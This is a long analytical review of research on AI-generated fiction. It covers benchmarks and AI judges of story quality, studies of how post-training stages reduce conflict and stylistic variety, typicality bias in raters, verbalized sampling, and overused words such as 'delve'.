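*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) measures how well automatic judges predict what readers like. Its test has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, averaging 550 words per story. In each pair, the story posted later had clearly more upvotes, despite having less time to collect them. The researchers also balanced the pairs for length, because readers had preferred the longer story in 65% of them.

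Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best ready-made judge and picked the more popular story 73% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so 70% of the time, and small open models between about 56% and 66%. Models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 other pairs of stories reached 78%. One of these was a reward model that uses the same formula for raters' choices as ordinary preference tuning. Accuracy fell to 72% when a trained judge wrote out its reasons before choosing.

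These results are weak evidence about ornate prose, since people wrote all the stories and Reddit users often vote for a joke or a twist. In a test on model writing, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Human readers agreed with it only 56.4% of the time. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart unless the stories were very similar, which is quite possible since models tend to repeat themselves.

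The trained judge also did poorly on five collections of writing assembled by other researchers, largely from model text and edits to it. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them, which is close to chance, and 67% on the fifth. A judge that predicts which human story Reddit will like evidently can't be relied on to improve a model's draft.

Model judges can also favor stories by other models. Rajendhran and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare stories by 14 models with published human stories for the same 45 prompts. On an Elo scale, GPT-5.4 scored 1574, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1468 and the human stories scored 1464. By the usual Elo formula, the judge would prefer GPT-5.4's story to the human one about 65% of the time. The researchers' own small model, which they had trained with rewards from the same judge, came next with 1419, ahead of the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its rank may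 partly reflect how well it learned the judge's preferences.

### What happens over several chapters

Length makes a recurring device much more noticeable. If a model writes that something "hummed" once every 1,000 words on average, a reader of one 550-word story has about a 42% chance of seeing it at all, while a reader of a 90,000-word novel will see it about 90 times. Punchy contrasts may be lively for a page, but they are tiring over a chapter. *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, describes chatbot prose as a run of such contrasts that leaves the reader "punch-drunk".

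Repetition might also cause more repetition. When a model writes chapter nine, its prompt normally includes some or all of the earlier chapters, and it tends to continue in the same manner. A mention of humming machinery in chapter two may therefore make later mentions more likely. To take an invented example, suppose the chance of a stock gesture is 10% in the first scene and rises by two percentage points each time the model uses it. Over 50 scenes, the gesture would appear about 8.5 times on average, compared with 5 if the chance stayed at 10%. The size of the real effect is unknown.

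EQ-Bench's Longform test asks for eight chapters of about 1,000 words each, which a language model then grades. Before writing, the tested model has to plan the story, criticise its plan for typical machine habits and revise it. EQ-Bench publishes the whole process for a September 2025 version of Qwen3-Max, which wrote a story from the prompt "Gods wore sneakers".

In the first plan, a speech pacifies Ares, the god of war. Qwen's criticism compares this to a TED Talk and warns against neat endings. The revised plan promises lean prose without "lyrical overreach", then gives an example of a suitable metaphor: "His sneakers looked like they'd walked through every bad decision he'd ever made." This is another eyeball kick, which treats bad decisions as something sneakers can walk through, like puddles.

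Qwen3-Max's chapters averaged 73.2, but the story's final score was only 58.8. On the same prompt, EQ-Bench's reports give 61.6 and 50.7 for Mistral Medium 3, and 41.3 and 34.5 for Qwen3 14B. All three stories scored 16–20% below their chapter averages. The chapters may be less enjoyable together than apart, or the grader may be stricter about whole stories. This comparison covers only one prompt and three models from 2025.

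Rajendhran and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge newer models' stories of up to 12,000 words on the Longform test's twelve criteria. Most open models' stories got worse with length, fell well short of the requested length, or both. Gemma 4 31B kept up its quality only by writing progressively shorter stories. A short text can get an inflated score because it has fewer sentences for the judge to fault, so a fair test of long fiction has to check the word count as well as the prose.

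### Counting without a judge

Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI companies and so has an interest in the question, objects to EQ-Bench's related Creative Writing ranking because its grader is based on Claude 3.7. It also criticises grading by simple checklists, since a poem can meet a request for eight lines about the moon and still be dull.

EQ-Bench's Slop Score avoids relying on a judge's taste by counting overused wording. According to *Slop Guard* (2026), which describes a program that flags such wording, the score's data shows that "delves" became 25 times as common after 2023, and "showcasing" and "underscores" about nine times as common. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues published the same figures for the abstracts of biomedical papers, so the figures probably describe scientific writing rather than fiction, where words like "underscores" are rarely a problem.

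*NC Bench*, from Novelcrafter, which makes software for novelists, also uses mechanical tests instead of AI judges. By late 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon both scored about 96% overall, although that figure includes tasks such as extracting data. On 1 June 2026, NC Bench tested a scene by Claude Opus 4.8 in which old friends meet again. The scene scored 100% for its names and for avoiding clichés, 95.6% for avoiding typical AI words and 86.8% for avoiding typical AI adverbs.

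Newer models can evidently avoid much of the known vocabulary, at least in a short scene. But a word count could easily miss the image of the shattering jar, because "jar", "laughter" and "amber" are all ordinary words. An eyeball kick comes from the combination of words, so a model could produce a new one in every paragraph without repeating a word.

### Readers who enjoy it

Alexander considers why the experts' opinion should count for more if most people like this prose. He defines bad taste as overusing easy tricks that everyone naturally likes but that people with long exposure find irritating. He says his small daughter gets more joy from a song called "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers getting from anything. He argues that if critics ruled out the easy tricks and then the moderately difficult ones, only a few geniuses could make art and only a few connoisseurs could enjoy it.

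The lay ratings support his view for five-sentence stories. Those readers preferred the models' versions, even though they could usually recognise them. But Ismayilzada and colleagues asked whether a story was creative, original, surprising and effective, not whether anyone wanted to read more, and a reader can admire ornate prose without wanting eight chapters of it.

Alexander's definition also makes irritation depend on exposure, and a novel gives readers a lot of it. A reader who enjoys the first jar of laughter may be as tired of jars by chapter nine as an expert is after reading 431 stories. Not every reader will tire of them, since many people happily read one romance after another with the same devices in each.

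Ratings of short stories can't settle which kind of reader is more common. To test whether the prose wears readers out, researchers could ask two groups to rate the ninth chapter of a model's novel, one after reading the first eight chapters and the other after reading a plain summary of them. If it does, the first group should rate the chapter lower. The researchers would need to repeat this with a human novel, because people get tired of those too. They should also record where readers stop, since some of the first group would probably give up before chapter nine.

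## One story continued by four stages of the same model

Most of the comparisons so far are between finished models and human writers, so they can't show when in training the difference arose. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of one model finish the same stories. The versions, all from the Instruct line of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, are the base model and the models saved after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

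Most of the stories, 3,023 of them, appeared in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from Tell Me A Story, a collection that 28 writers produced from prompts in workshops, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can post fiction. Li and colleagues cut each story at four points, after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. They had each version of the model write the rest five times from every cut, and compared the results with the author's own ending.

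All four versions come from the same base model and continue the same openings, so any change in the endings between the SFT and DPO versions must come from the DPO stage. The comparison with human writing is also fairer than in studies where a model wrote a prompt from a finished story, because the author's ending and the model's continue the same pages. The author did have the advantage of knowing where the story was going.

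### Measuring flatness

The first measure concerns how a story moves from topic to topic. Li and colleagues turned every sentence into an embedding and measured the distance from each sentence to the next. They then calculated how uneven those distances are:

unevenness = standard deviation of the distances / average distance

A story scores higher if it lingers on one subject and then leaps to another than if it advances in equal steps, regardless of its overall speed. In the *New Yorker* endings, the finished model's average step was 1.167, slightly longer than the human authors' 1.133, but its steps varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.095 compared with 0.117.

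Here is an invented example of an uneven step:

> "I could do us some eggs," Daniel said.
>
> The van went on Thursday.

A more even version would have Daniel and Mara eat the eggs, talk about what they could sell, and agree on the van. Li and colleagues found this contrast when they read pairs of endings with very different scores. In one human ending, a snorkeller floats and wishes the moment would last, then a bell clangs from the boat for lunch. Given the same opening, the finished model wrote continuous suspense about a shadow on the seabed.

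Randomly shuffling the sentences within each ending lowered the human score by 0.023, to about the finished model's score before shuffling, and lowered the model's score by only 0.005. Much of the unevenness in the human endings therefore comes from the order of their sentences.

For the second measure, a classifier gave each sentence whichever of 28 emotion labels fitted it best. Li and colleagues grouped anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as "conflict", and surprise, curiosity, confusion and realisation as "surprise and curiosity". The third measure uses embeddings designed to capture a sentence's style and ignore its subject. They averaged these embeddings over each ending and calculated how much the averages vary between stories, with the variation among human authors set at 1.

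### The *New Yorker* endings, stage by stage

The emotion rows give the percentage of sentences with each kind of label.

| Measure | Human authors | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
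| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Variation in style | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Conflict falls by 39 percentage points from the base model to the finished one. SFT accounts for 36 of those points and leaves conflict at about half the human level. DPO, the preference-tuning stage, lowers it by only two more points, so preference tuning is probably not the main cause of the loss of conflict, at least in this model. DPO does, however, halve surprise and curiosity and remove over 40% of the remaining variation in style. RLVR changes very little.

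Karouzos and colleagues also found evidence that RLVR does not cause the loss of variety. Besides the usual sequence, they tested versions of the small Olmo 3 model that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO. On the short-story task, these versions kept nearly all of the base model's variety. Their stories were no better in quality, and the AI judge preferred them to the base model's only half the time.

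The base model wrote more than twice as many conflict sentences as the human authors and fewer than half as many neutral ones, and its style varied six times as much. Post-training moved the model towards the human level and then past it. The word "flattening" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the model's writing was humanlike before post-training.

Li and colleagues suggest that highly emotional genres are over-represented on the web, where base models learn to write. That can't be the full explanation, because the excess of conflict appears only in the *New Yorker* endings. On the workshop stories, 12.2% of the base model's sentences and 11.2% of the human authors' sentences contained conflict, and on StoryStar the figures were 9.7% and 9.9%. Surprise and curiosity were too high for all three sources.

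Some of the base model's *New Yorker* endings may have been incoherent. They averaged 12 sentences of about 41 words each, while the authors' endings averaged 56 sentences of about 16 words. Li and colleagues generated everything at a temperature of 1.2, and temperatures above 1 make a model pick unlikely words more often. A base model spreads its probability over more words than a tuned one, so this setting probably disrupts it more. The classifier has to label every sentence, even a garbled one, and "confusion" counts towards surprise.

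### Less anger, but no more affection

The warmth row, which combines admiration, approval, caring, gratitude, love and joy, is relevant to the complaint that characters compliment each other. After SFT it stays between 4.5% and 5.7%, below the human authors' 6.4%. Neutral narration replaced most of the angry sentences, and fear ended slightly above the human level. The experiment therefore supports the complaint that characters avoid conflict, but not that they flatter each other.

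The classifier's percentages can't rule out flattery, though, because it is poor at recognising some kinds of warmth. It found only one of the 19 sentences labelled as caring in its test set. The percentages also cover both narration and dialogue, so a handful of unearned compliments, such as the sentence in which Daniel calls Mara remarkable, would barely change them in a 43-sentence ending.

The conflict figure has a similar weakness. Daniel's offer to cook eggs is part of a quarrel, but a classifier that reads one sentence at a time would probably label it neutral or caring. A drop in angry sentences could therefore mean that the model had learned to convey anger through subtext. That seems unlikely, because model-written villains declared their feelings openly in Yi and colleagues' experiment, but sentence labels can't rule it out.

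The labels are fairly rough. GPT-5.5 labelled 12,000 sentences of literary prose, and Li and colleagues trained the classifier on most of them. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5 reasonably well (kappa 0.68), and the classifier assigned 66% of its test sentences to the correct one of four groups. Li and colleagues argue that these errors affect human and model text alike, so the real gap would be larger than the measured one. That holds if the classifier is equally accurate on both, but none of its test sentences came from the models' endings.

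### Three kinds of story, one kind of ending

The human-written endings differ considerably across the three sources. Conflict and surprise together account for 41.0% of sentences in the *New Yorker* endings, 26.5% in the workshop stories and 23.2% on StoryStar. In the finished model's endings, they account for 20.7%, 19.5% and 17.3%, which narrows the gap between the *New Yorker* and StoryStar from 17.8 percentage points to 3.4.

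Style converges even more, although the prompt told the model to keep the tone, style and narrative voice of the opening. On a scale where 0 means two sets of sentences have the same mix of styles, the largest distance between two human sources is 0.61, while the finished model's endings for different sources are at most 0.01 apart.

The *New Yorker* stories change most because they start furthest from the model's final style, which is close to ordinary amateur fiction. On the same scale, training moved the model's endings closer to the human workshop stories, from 0.088 to 0.018, but further from the human *New Yorker* endings, from 0.245 to 0.516. Testing only StoryStar would have suggested that the finished model imitates human style rather well.

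These changes might just be good editing. An editor also cuts melodrama, smooths awkward jumps and makes the style consistent, and the base model's endings had plenty to cut. Li and colleagues give two answers to this objection. One is that training overshoots, leaving the finished model further from the human distribution of emotions than the base model was. Training does overshoot, but whether the finished model ends up further away depends on how distance is measured. In percentage points, only neutral narration moved further from the human figure, from 15.5 points below it to 16.4 above. Conflict moved closer, from 26.7 points above to 12.3 below.

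Their better answer is that *The New Yorker* is known for its editing, yet its stories have more conflict, more surprise and a more distinctive style than those from the two amateur sources. If editing flattened fiction, the most heavily edited stories ought to be the flattest. This isn't quite conclusive, because the magazine also chooses its writers, and its editors may tone down what those writers submit. Comparing submitted drafts with the published versions would show what the editors change.

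### How much comes from the prompt

Li and colleagues acknowledge one gap in the design. The step from the base model to SFT, where most of the conflict disappears, changes the prompt as well as the model. The base model received only the opening of the story. The other three versions received it inside a chat template, the markers that show which text is the user's and where the model's reply begins, along with instructions to write fiction and finish the story in a given number of words.

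To separate the prompt's effect from that of training, the researchers gave the base model the same instructions in plain text. Its topic shifts didn't become more even. In the *New Yorker* endings, conflict and surprise together fell from 79.0% to 68.9%, still far above the SFT version's 36.5%. They hardly changed for the two amateur sources. The prompt therefore explains only a little of the change in emotion.

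Most of the apparent collapse in style, however, came from the instructions given to the model. This check used a matched set of stories, so its figures differ slightly. The base model's variation on the *New Yorker* stories was 3.02 times the human level without the instructions and 0.70 times with them. It then fell to 0.52 after SFT and 0.34 after DPO. The sixfold figure had already shrunk to 2.5 when Li and colleagues based every average on eight sentences, because averages over very few sentences vary more by chance. It therefore does not show that base models have six times the stylistic range of *New Yorker* authors.

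The check left out the chat template, which can reduce variety without any change to the model. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five small tuned models the same instructions with and without their usual templates. They had each model write ten responses to each of 512 prompts per task and measured how much the ten differed in meaning. For premises from r/WritingPrompts, dropping the template raised the difference by 18–37%. For two sets of very short everyday stories, it roughly doubled the difference in three of the five models.

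Even putting only the plain words "user" and "assistant" before each turn led to less varied output than the bare instruction did. Asking for creativity hardly helped with stories. In a Llama model with about three billion parameters, it raised the variety score for r/WritingPrompts stories from 0.33 to 0.34, while removing the template raised it to 0.48. Yun and colleagues think tuned models learn to associate the template with a narrow way of answering.

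A writer with access to a model's raw prompt could try leaving out the chat template, but the quality may drop. On general questions, a reward model scored answers written with the template higher. Yun and colleagues didn't grade the stories, and some of the extra variety may come from replies that don't stick to the task.

Their result makes the step from base to SFT harder to interpret but doesn't affect the later steps, because the SFT, DPO and RLVR versions all used the same template and instructions. The change from SFT to DPO is therefore the best evidence that preference tuning is responsible. Li and colleagues also compared the five endings that each version wrote from the same cut, which avoids comparing one model with thousands of authors. The variation among those endings was 0.83 times the base model's after SFT and 0.37 times after DPO. DPO doesn't make every feature more uniform,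 though, since topic shifts in the workshop stories never became more even than they were after SFT.

An unrelated measure gives a similar picture for an older model. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, had a separate base model read ten answers to one prompt in a row. If the answers are alike, the reader can predict the last one better after seeing the other nine. Their score is:

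D = C × a

Here a is how surprising the last answer still is, and C is how plausible the answers are individually, which stops gibberish from counting as variety. The score fell with each training stage of Olmo 2 7B, from base to SFT to DPO to RLVR. But the answers were at most 100 tokens long and mostly not fiction, and the base model was again run without a template.

### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

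The stage-by-stage results come from one model. For three others, Li and colleagues compared only the base and finished versions. The table covers the *New Yorker* endings. The human figures differ slightly because each comparison used a different subset of the stories.

| Model | Conflict and surprise: human | Base | Finished | Unevenness: human | Base | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B | 41.0% | 79.2% | 20.7% | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
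| Qwen2.5 32B | 41.0% | 67.6% | 38.9% | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% | 68.4% | 35.3% | 0.103 | 0.084 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.1% | 55.1% | 32.8% | 0.107 | 0.096 | 0.095 |

In every row, the base model's stories are more emotional than the human authors' stories, and post-training reduces the excess. Only Olmo ends far below the human level. The other three models finish within about two points of it, and on the amateur stories they still write more conflict and surprise than the human authors do. Li and colleagues call the emotional change their most consistent result across models, which is true of its direction but not of where the models finish relative to human authors.

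The finding on topic shifts is more general. All four finished models shift topics more evenly than the human authors do, on all three sources. Post-training isn't always responsible, since Gemma's base model was already almost as even on the *New Yorker* stories as its finished model. Style is the least consistent of the three measures. On the *New Yorker* stories, Gemma's stylistic variation fell from 0.47 times the human level to 0.09 times, while Llama's barely changed. None of these three base models varied as much as the human authors, which is another reason to distrust the sixfold figure.

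*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) used a different method and also found that base models fell short of human writers. At each point in a story from the *New Yorker* (2010 to 2019) or the Tell Me A Story collection, one of 28 models wrote the next sentence. Sui then used the same model to calculate how surprising its sentence and the author's were. The author's was typically two to four times as surprising.

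A model is bound to assign a fairly high probability to a sentence it has just generated, so Sui relied mainly on a measure that subtracts how likely the sentence would be without the preceding story. The gap remained under this measure, and it appeared in base models too, though it was larger in finished and reasoning models. A base model can evidently put a lot of anger into a story and still be more predictable than a human author.

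### Whether the variety was worth having

Li and colleagues make no claim about quality and didn't ask readers whether the flatter endings were worse. Variety can come from bad writing as well as good, so *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only outputs that are good enough to use. By that measure, post-trained models produce more variety in meaning than base models. Suppose a base model writes sixteen stories and only four are readable, each of a different kind, while a tuned model writes sixteen readable stories of six kinds. The tuned model repeats itself more but gives the reader more kinds of readable story to choose from.

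That work also found that preference tuning made creative writing more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure. Karouzos and colleagues found much the same in the small Olmo 3 Think model. On the short-story task, its score for variety of phrasing rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished one, even though the stories became more alike in meaning. Someone checking only for repeated phrases would have judged the finished model more original.

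*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, and includes a small experiment on readers' opinions of poems. Its first tasks reward unpredictability. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, which was already the base model's most common choice, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. At rock paper scissors, against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities, the large base model lost 15 more rounds in every 100 than it won. The tuned versions lost between 21 and 50 more than they won.

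The large base model and two of its tuned versions wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People recruited online compared the poems in pairs, with five poems from each model per topic. Some chose the more original poem, some the more pleasant one, and some the one they preferred. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, the most preferred poem on one, and the most pleasant poem on none.

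The coffee poems show the difference. The base model's poem is odd and not very good, with the line "Stimulate; neurotransmitters go insane." One of the tuned models' poems is generic. It begins "Rich aroma fills the air" and calls coffee "a soothing friend".

Across the contests, preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the raters whose choices train chat models have similar tastes, preference tuning would favour the mug. Li and colleagues list raters' conventional taste as one possible cause of flattening, and typicality bias, the preference for familiar wording, would have the same effect. Li and colleagues also list task-oriented prose in the SFT examples, which fits the early loss of conflict better because the Olmo endings had lost most of their anger before preference tuning began.

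## Raters who prefer familiar wording

Typicality bias leads people to pick the more familiar-sounding of two equally good answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this bias is a central cause of mode collapse and proposes a prompting method that recovers some of the lost variety.

The idea that raters prefer familiar wording comes from psychology. People like things more after repeated exposure, and they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to read. A rater who picks the description of held breath over the one of the kettle may do so simply because they have read about held breath many times before.

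### Measuring the bias

Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers to a prompt had the same correctness rating. They scored each answer's familiarity as its average log probability per token under the base versions of two large models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. A base model learns from a vast amount of ordinary writing, so it gives conventional text a higher probability.

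The more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM (standard error 0.07 for both), where 0 would mean no bias. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival won about 59% of the time.

An appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* adds two checks. The first used all 28,283 available pairs, adjusted statistically for correctness instead of matching on it, and gave slightly lower weights of 0.46 and 0.49. The second took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets, and five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52–62% of them. The second check is weaker because it doesn't control for quality and because GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets.

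Even the matched pairs don't fully isolate familiarity. An answer can be correct but muddled, and a base model would probably assign muddled prose a lower probability, so part of α may be a reasonable preference for clear writing. HelpSteer also isn't a fiction dataset, and correctness hardly applies to fiction.

### Why a slight bias sharpens a model's choices

Zhang and colleagues split the reward into the answer's real merit and a bonus for typicality:

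r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

In the general RLHF solution, training multiplies an answer's old probability by the exponential of r/β. The exponential of α/β times the log of a probability is that probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the old probability adds one to the power:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

If several answers have equal merit, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. The tuned model's probabilities are then the old ones raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to sum to one.

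Suppose a model has to name a heroine and four names are equally suitable. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the power is 3.

| Name | Before tuning | Cubed | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 40% | 0.064 | 64% |
| Clara | 30% | 0.027 | 27% |
| Ruth | 20% | 0.008 | 8% |
| Winifred | 10% | 0.001 | 1% |

Dividing the cubes by their sum, 0.1, gives the last column. The share of heroines named Winifred falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, although no rater thought it a worse name. If the raters had not preferred familiar names, the four names would have kept their original shares.

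However, the 0.57 from HelpSteer can't go directly into this formula, because it weights the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer, but in a 500-token story, averaging divides the name's log probability by 500. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, Mara's lead over Winifred would then grow only from 4:1 to 4.06:1.

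The effect on the story as a whole is larger. If one story's tokens are on average 20% more probable than another's, the same weight multiplies that story's frequency relative to the other by about 2.8. A bias of the measured size could therefore favour conventional stories without much changing how often any particular name appears.

"Elara" is a difficult case for the theory. If tuning only raises the base model's probabilities to a power, their order doesn't change, so the most likely choice should stay the same. That fits West and Potts's experiment with random numbers, where 7 was the most common choice both before and after tuning. But in the web fiction that Hamilton and Mimno searched, "Mara" was about seven times as common as "Elara", and Olmo still wrote "Elara" far more often. If Olmo's base model also used "Mara" more than "Elara", typicality bias alone would have favoured "Mara".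 Supervised fine-tuning may have made "Elara" the more likely name before preference tuning began, since preference tuning normally starts from the fine-tuned model, not from the base model as Zhang and colleagues assume.

### Asking for five answers with probabilities

In the paper's main example, a model is asked five times for a joke about coffee and answers each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Verbalized sampling changes the request to something like "generate five jokes about coffee with their probabilities". The user or a program then draws one of the five at random.

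Zhang and colleagues reason that each prompt has its own most likely answer. A request for one joke will most likely return the joke the model produces most often, while a request for five jokes with their probabilities will most likely return a varied set. The user can increase variety further by asking only for answers with a probability below a threshold such as 0.1.

The model writes these probabilities as text, and they may differ from the ones it uses to pick tokens, but they can still be informative. When Claude 4 Sonnet named US states and gave a probability for each, the average probabilities over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. It kept naming California and Texas when the request didn't ask for probabilities.

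For the writing tests, ten models continued poems and stories and wrote jokes on set topics, with 100 prompts per task and 30 outputs per prompt. The automatic score in the table runs from 0, when outputs are identical, to 100, when they have nothing in common in meaning. Thirty people per task also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
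|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list provides nearly all of the benefit for jokes. For stories, it provides more than half of the gain in the automatic score, but human readers hardly noticed a difference until the prompt also asked for probabilities.

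*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method less effective on simple questions that have many correct answers. With up to 50 answers per question from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers reached 89.8% coverage, while the original verbalized sampling prompt reached 68.6%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 79.2%. Asking for probabilities may be worthwhile in a story prompt, but not when the task is to fill a list.

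One story prompt in Zhang and colleagues' tests was the opening "Without a goodbye". In three direct attempts, Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam wonders why. Verbalized sampling produced three different stories, in which a friend announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe goes out, and a disc jockey collapses at his turntables. The prose is less fresh than the plots. Before the star goes out, the universe "had always hummed with the silent symphony of distant suns", and the disc jockey has been playing records for forty years, as long as Elias had kept his lighthouse.

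Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The smaller models also lost more quality, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that five answers take more time and tokens than one. A novelist who wants five complete versions of a chapter would pay for all five and use only one. Quality also falls if a single request asks for too many answers.

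Asking for five short plans would take fewer tokens. For the scene about the hidden debts, a model might give Mara's forgiveness a probability of 0.45 and her driving off in the firm's van 0.05. The writer could then request the van scene in full. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

They also applied the method to poems at each training stage of Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama. The 70-billion-parameter base model had a variety score of 45.4. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30 throughout, about two thirds of the base level.

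These results support the remedy better than they support the theory. With direct requests, variety fell by 24.6 points after SFT and by another 10 after DPO. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SFT can reduce variety too, but SFT doesn't use raters' comparisons, so typicality bias in preference data can't explain that part of the loss.

### A character who changes his mind

The dialogue test used conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. GPT-4.1 played the persuader, and the tested model played the other person, with a persona based on the real participant. At each turn, the tested model wrote several possible replies with a probability for each, and the program drew one.

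In Zhang and colleagues' published example, the reluctant donor first can't afford anything, then considers ten cents, and finally keeps the full $2 because groceries are tight. Readers who complain that model-written characters give in too easily would presumably welcome this. Across 200 test conversations, verbalized sampling produced donations closer to what people actually gave than direct prompting did. GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling did about as well as a small Llama model trained on the human conversations.

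The replies also used a wider range of words, approaching the human level, but they were still harder to read than human replies. That would be a problem in a script, where most characters should be able to say something simple. The test measured only one side of the conversation, so it can't show whether the two speakers sounded different from each other. The conversation was also a practical negotiation, with no plot or subtext to maintain.

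### The fluorescent lamp and the kitchen floor

In *Synonymix*, Chen and Kumar (2026) created fictional people for simulated surveys by having the open model gpt-oss-120b write 30 life stories from the details of real survey respondents, such as age, job, income and family. The facts differed from story to story, but the structure and style were remarkably similar, and several of the characters remembered a fluorescent lamp or a kitchen floor.

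Chen and Kumar added verbalized sampling, asking for life stories with a low probability, but the stories kept similar stock details. They report this in an appendix, for one model, and give no counts from before and after. However, life stories resemble character biographies much more than coffee jokes do.

The life story they publish shows how often the habit can recur. Its subject is a 26-year-old optometrist. As a boy, he sits on a cracked kitchen floor. Fluorescent lights buzz in his school laboratory, and a fluorescent light flickers in the break room just before he loses his job. All six scenes include a smell, from laundry detergent in the first to disinfectant in the last.

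Such details can survive because verbalized sampling offers a choice between whole answers, all written by the same model. If a model puts a smell in nearly every scene it writes, all five of its candidate scenes will probably have one, however different their plots are.

### Rare words that became common

Some of the best-known verbal tics used to be rare words, even though typicality bias should make common wording more common. In *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2025) identified 21 words that had suddenly spread through scientific abstracts, probably because scientists were using chat models. Among them, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024, and "underscores" rose from 4.5 to 45.2.

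Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training data caused the overuse of words such as "delve". A comparison of models was consistent with RLHF playing a part. Their small online study of readers' preferences gave less clear results, because participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words. By then "delve" was notorious, so some participants may have recognised it as a sign of ChatGPT.

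Juzek and Ward avoided that problem in a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They first had the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama model complete 9,853 abstracts from 2020. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the Instruct version used it 51.4 times. The Instruct version used 814 different words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors did.

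Llama Instruct then wrote hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward discarded those that contained any of the 21 notorious words. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a version containing many of the newly identified words with a version of similar length containing few. AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in that region where English is widely used. They excluded nearly half for failing the attention checks, answering too fast or completing too little, which left 4,039 ratings.

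Raters chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. This preference is statistically significant but too slight to notice from a few of their choices. Under the same formula as before, a model trained on these choices would write the favoured version about 72% of the time with β at 0.1, and 87% with β at 0.05.

The experiment doesn't show which words the raters liked, or even that they were reacting to the words. Llama wrote the two versions separately, so one could have been clearer or better organised. Changing a few words in otherwise identical abstracts would show whether the wording mattered. Juzek and Ward didn't train a model on the ratings, so it remains an inference that raters' preferences lead the model to overuse certain words. The preference may also not carry over to fiction, because the learned tone that suits a scientific abstract would be out of place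 in most dialogue.

Comparing a base model with its Instruct version also can't show whether SFT or preference tuning caused a difference, because the Instruct version has been through both. Juzek and Ward point out that no one has linked SFT to overused words, but that isn't evidence that SFT plays no part. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the work to six model families and 42,000 abstracts. Their program finds overused words without a hand-picked list, including plainer ones such as "suggest", "additionally" and "strategy". It also measures how much of the overuse appears after the base stage, but it too compares only base and Instruct versions.

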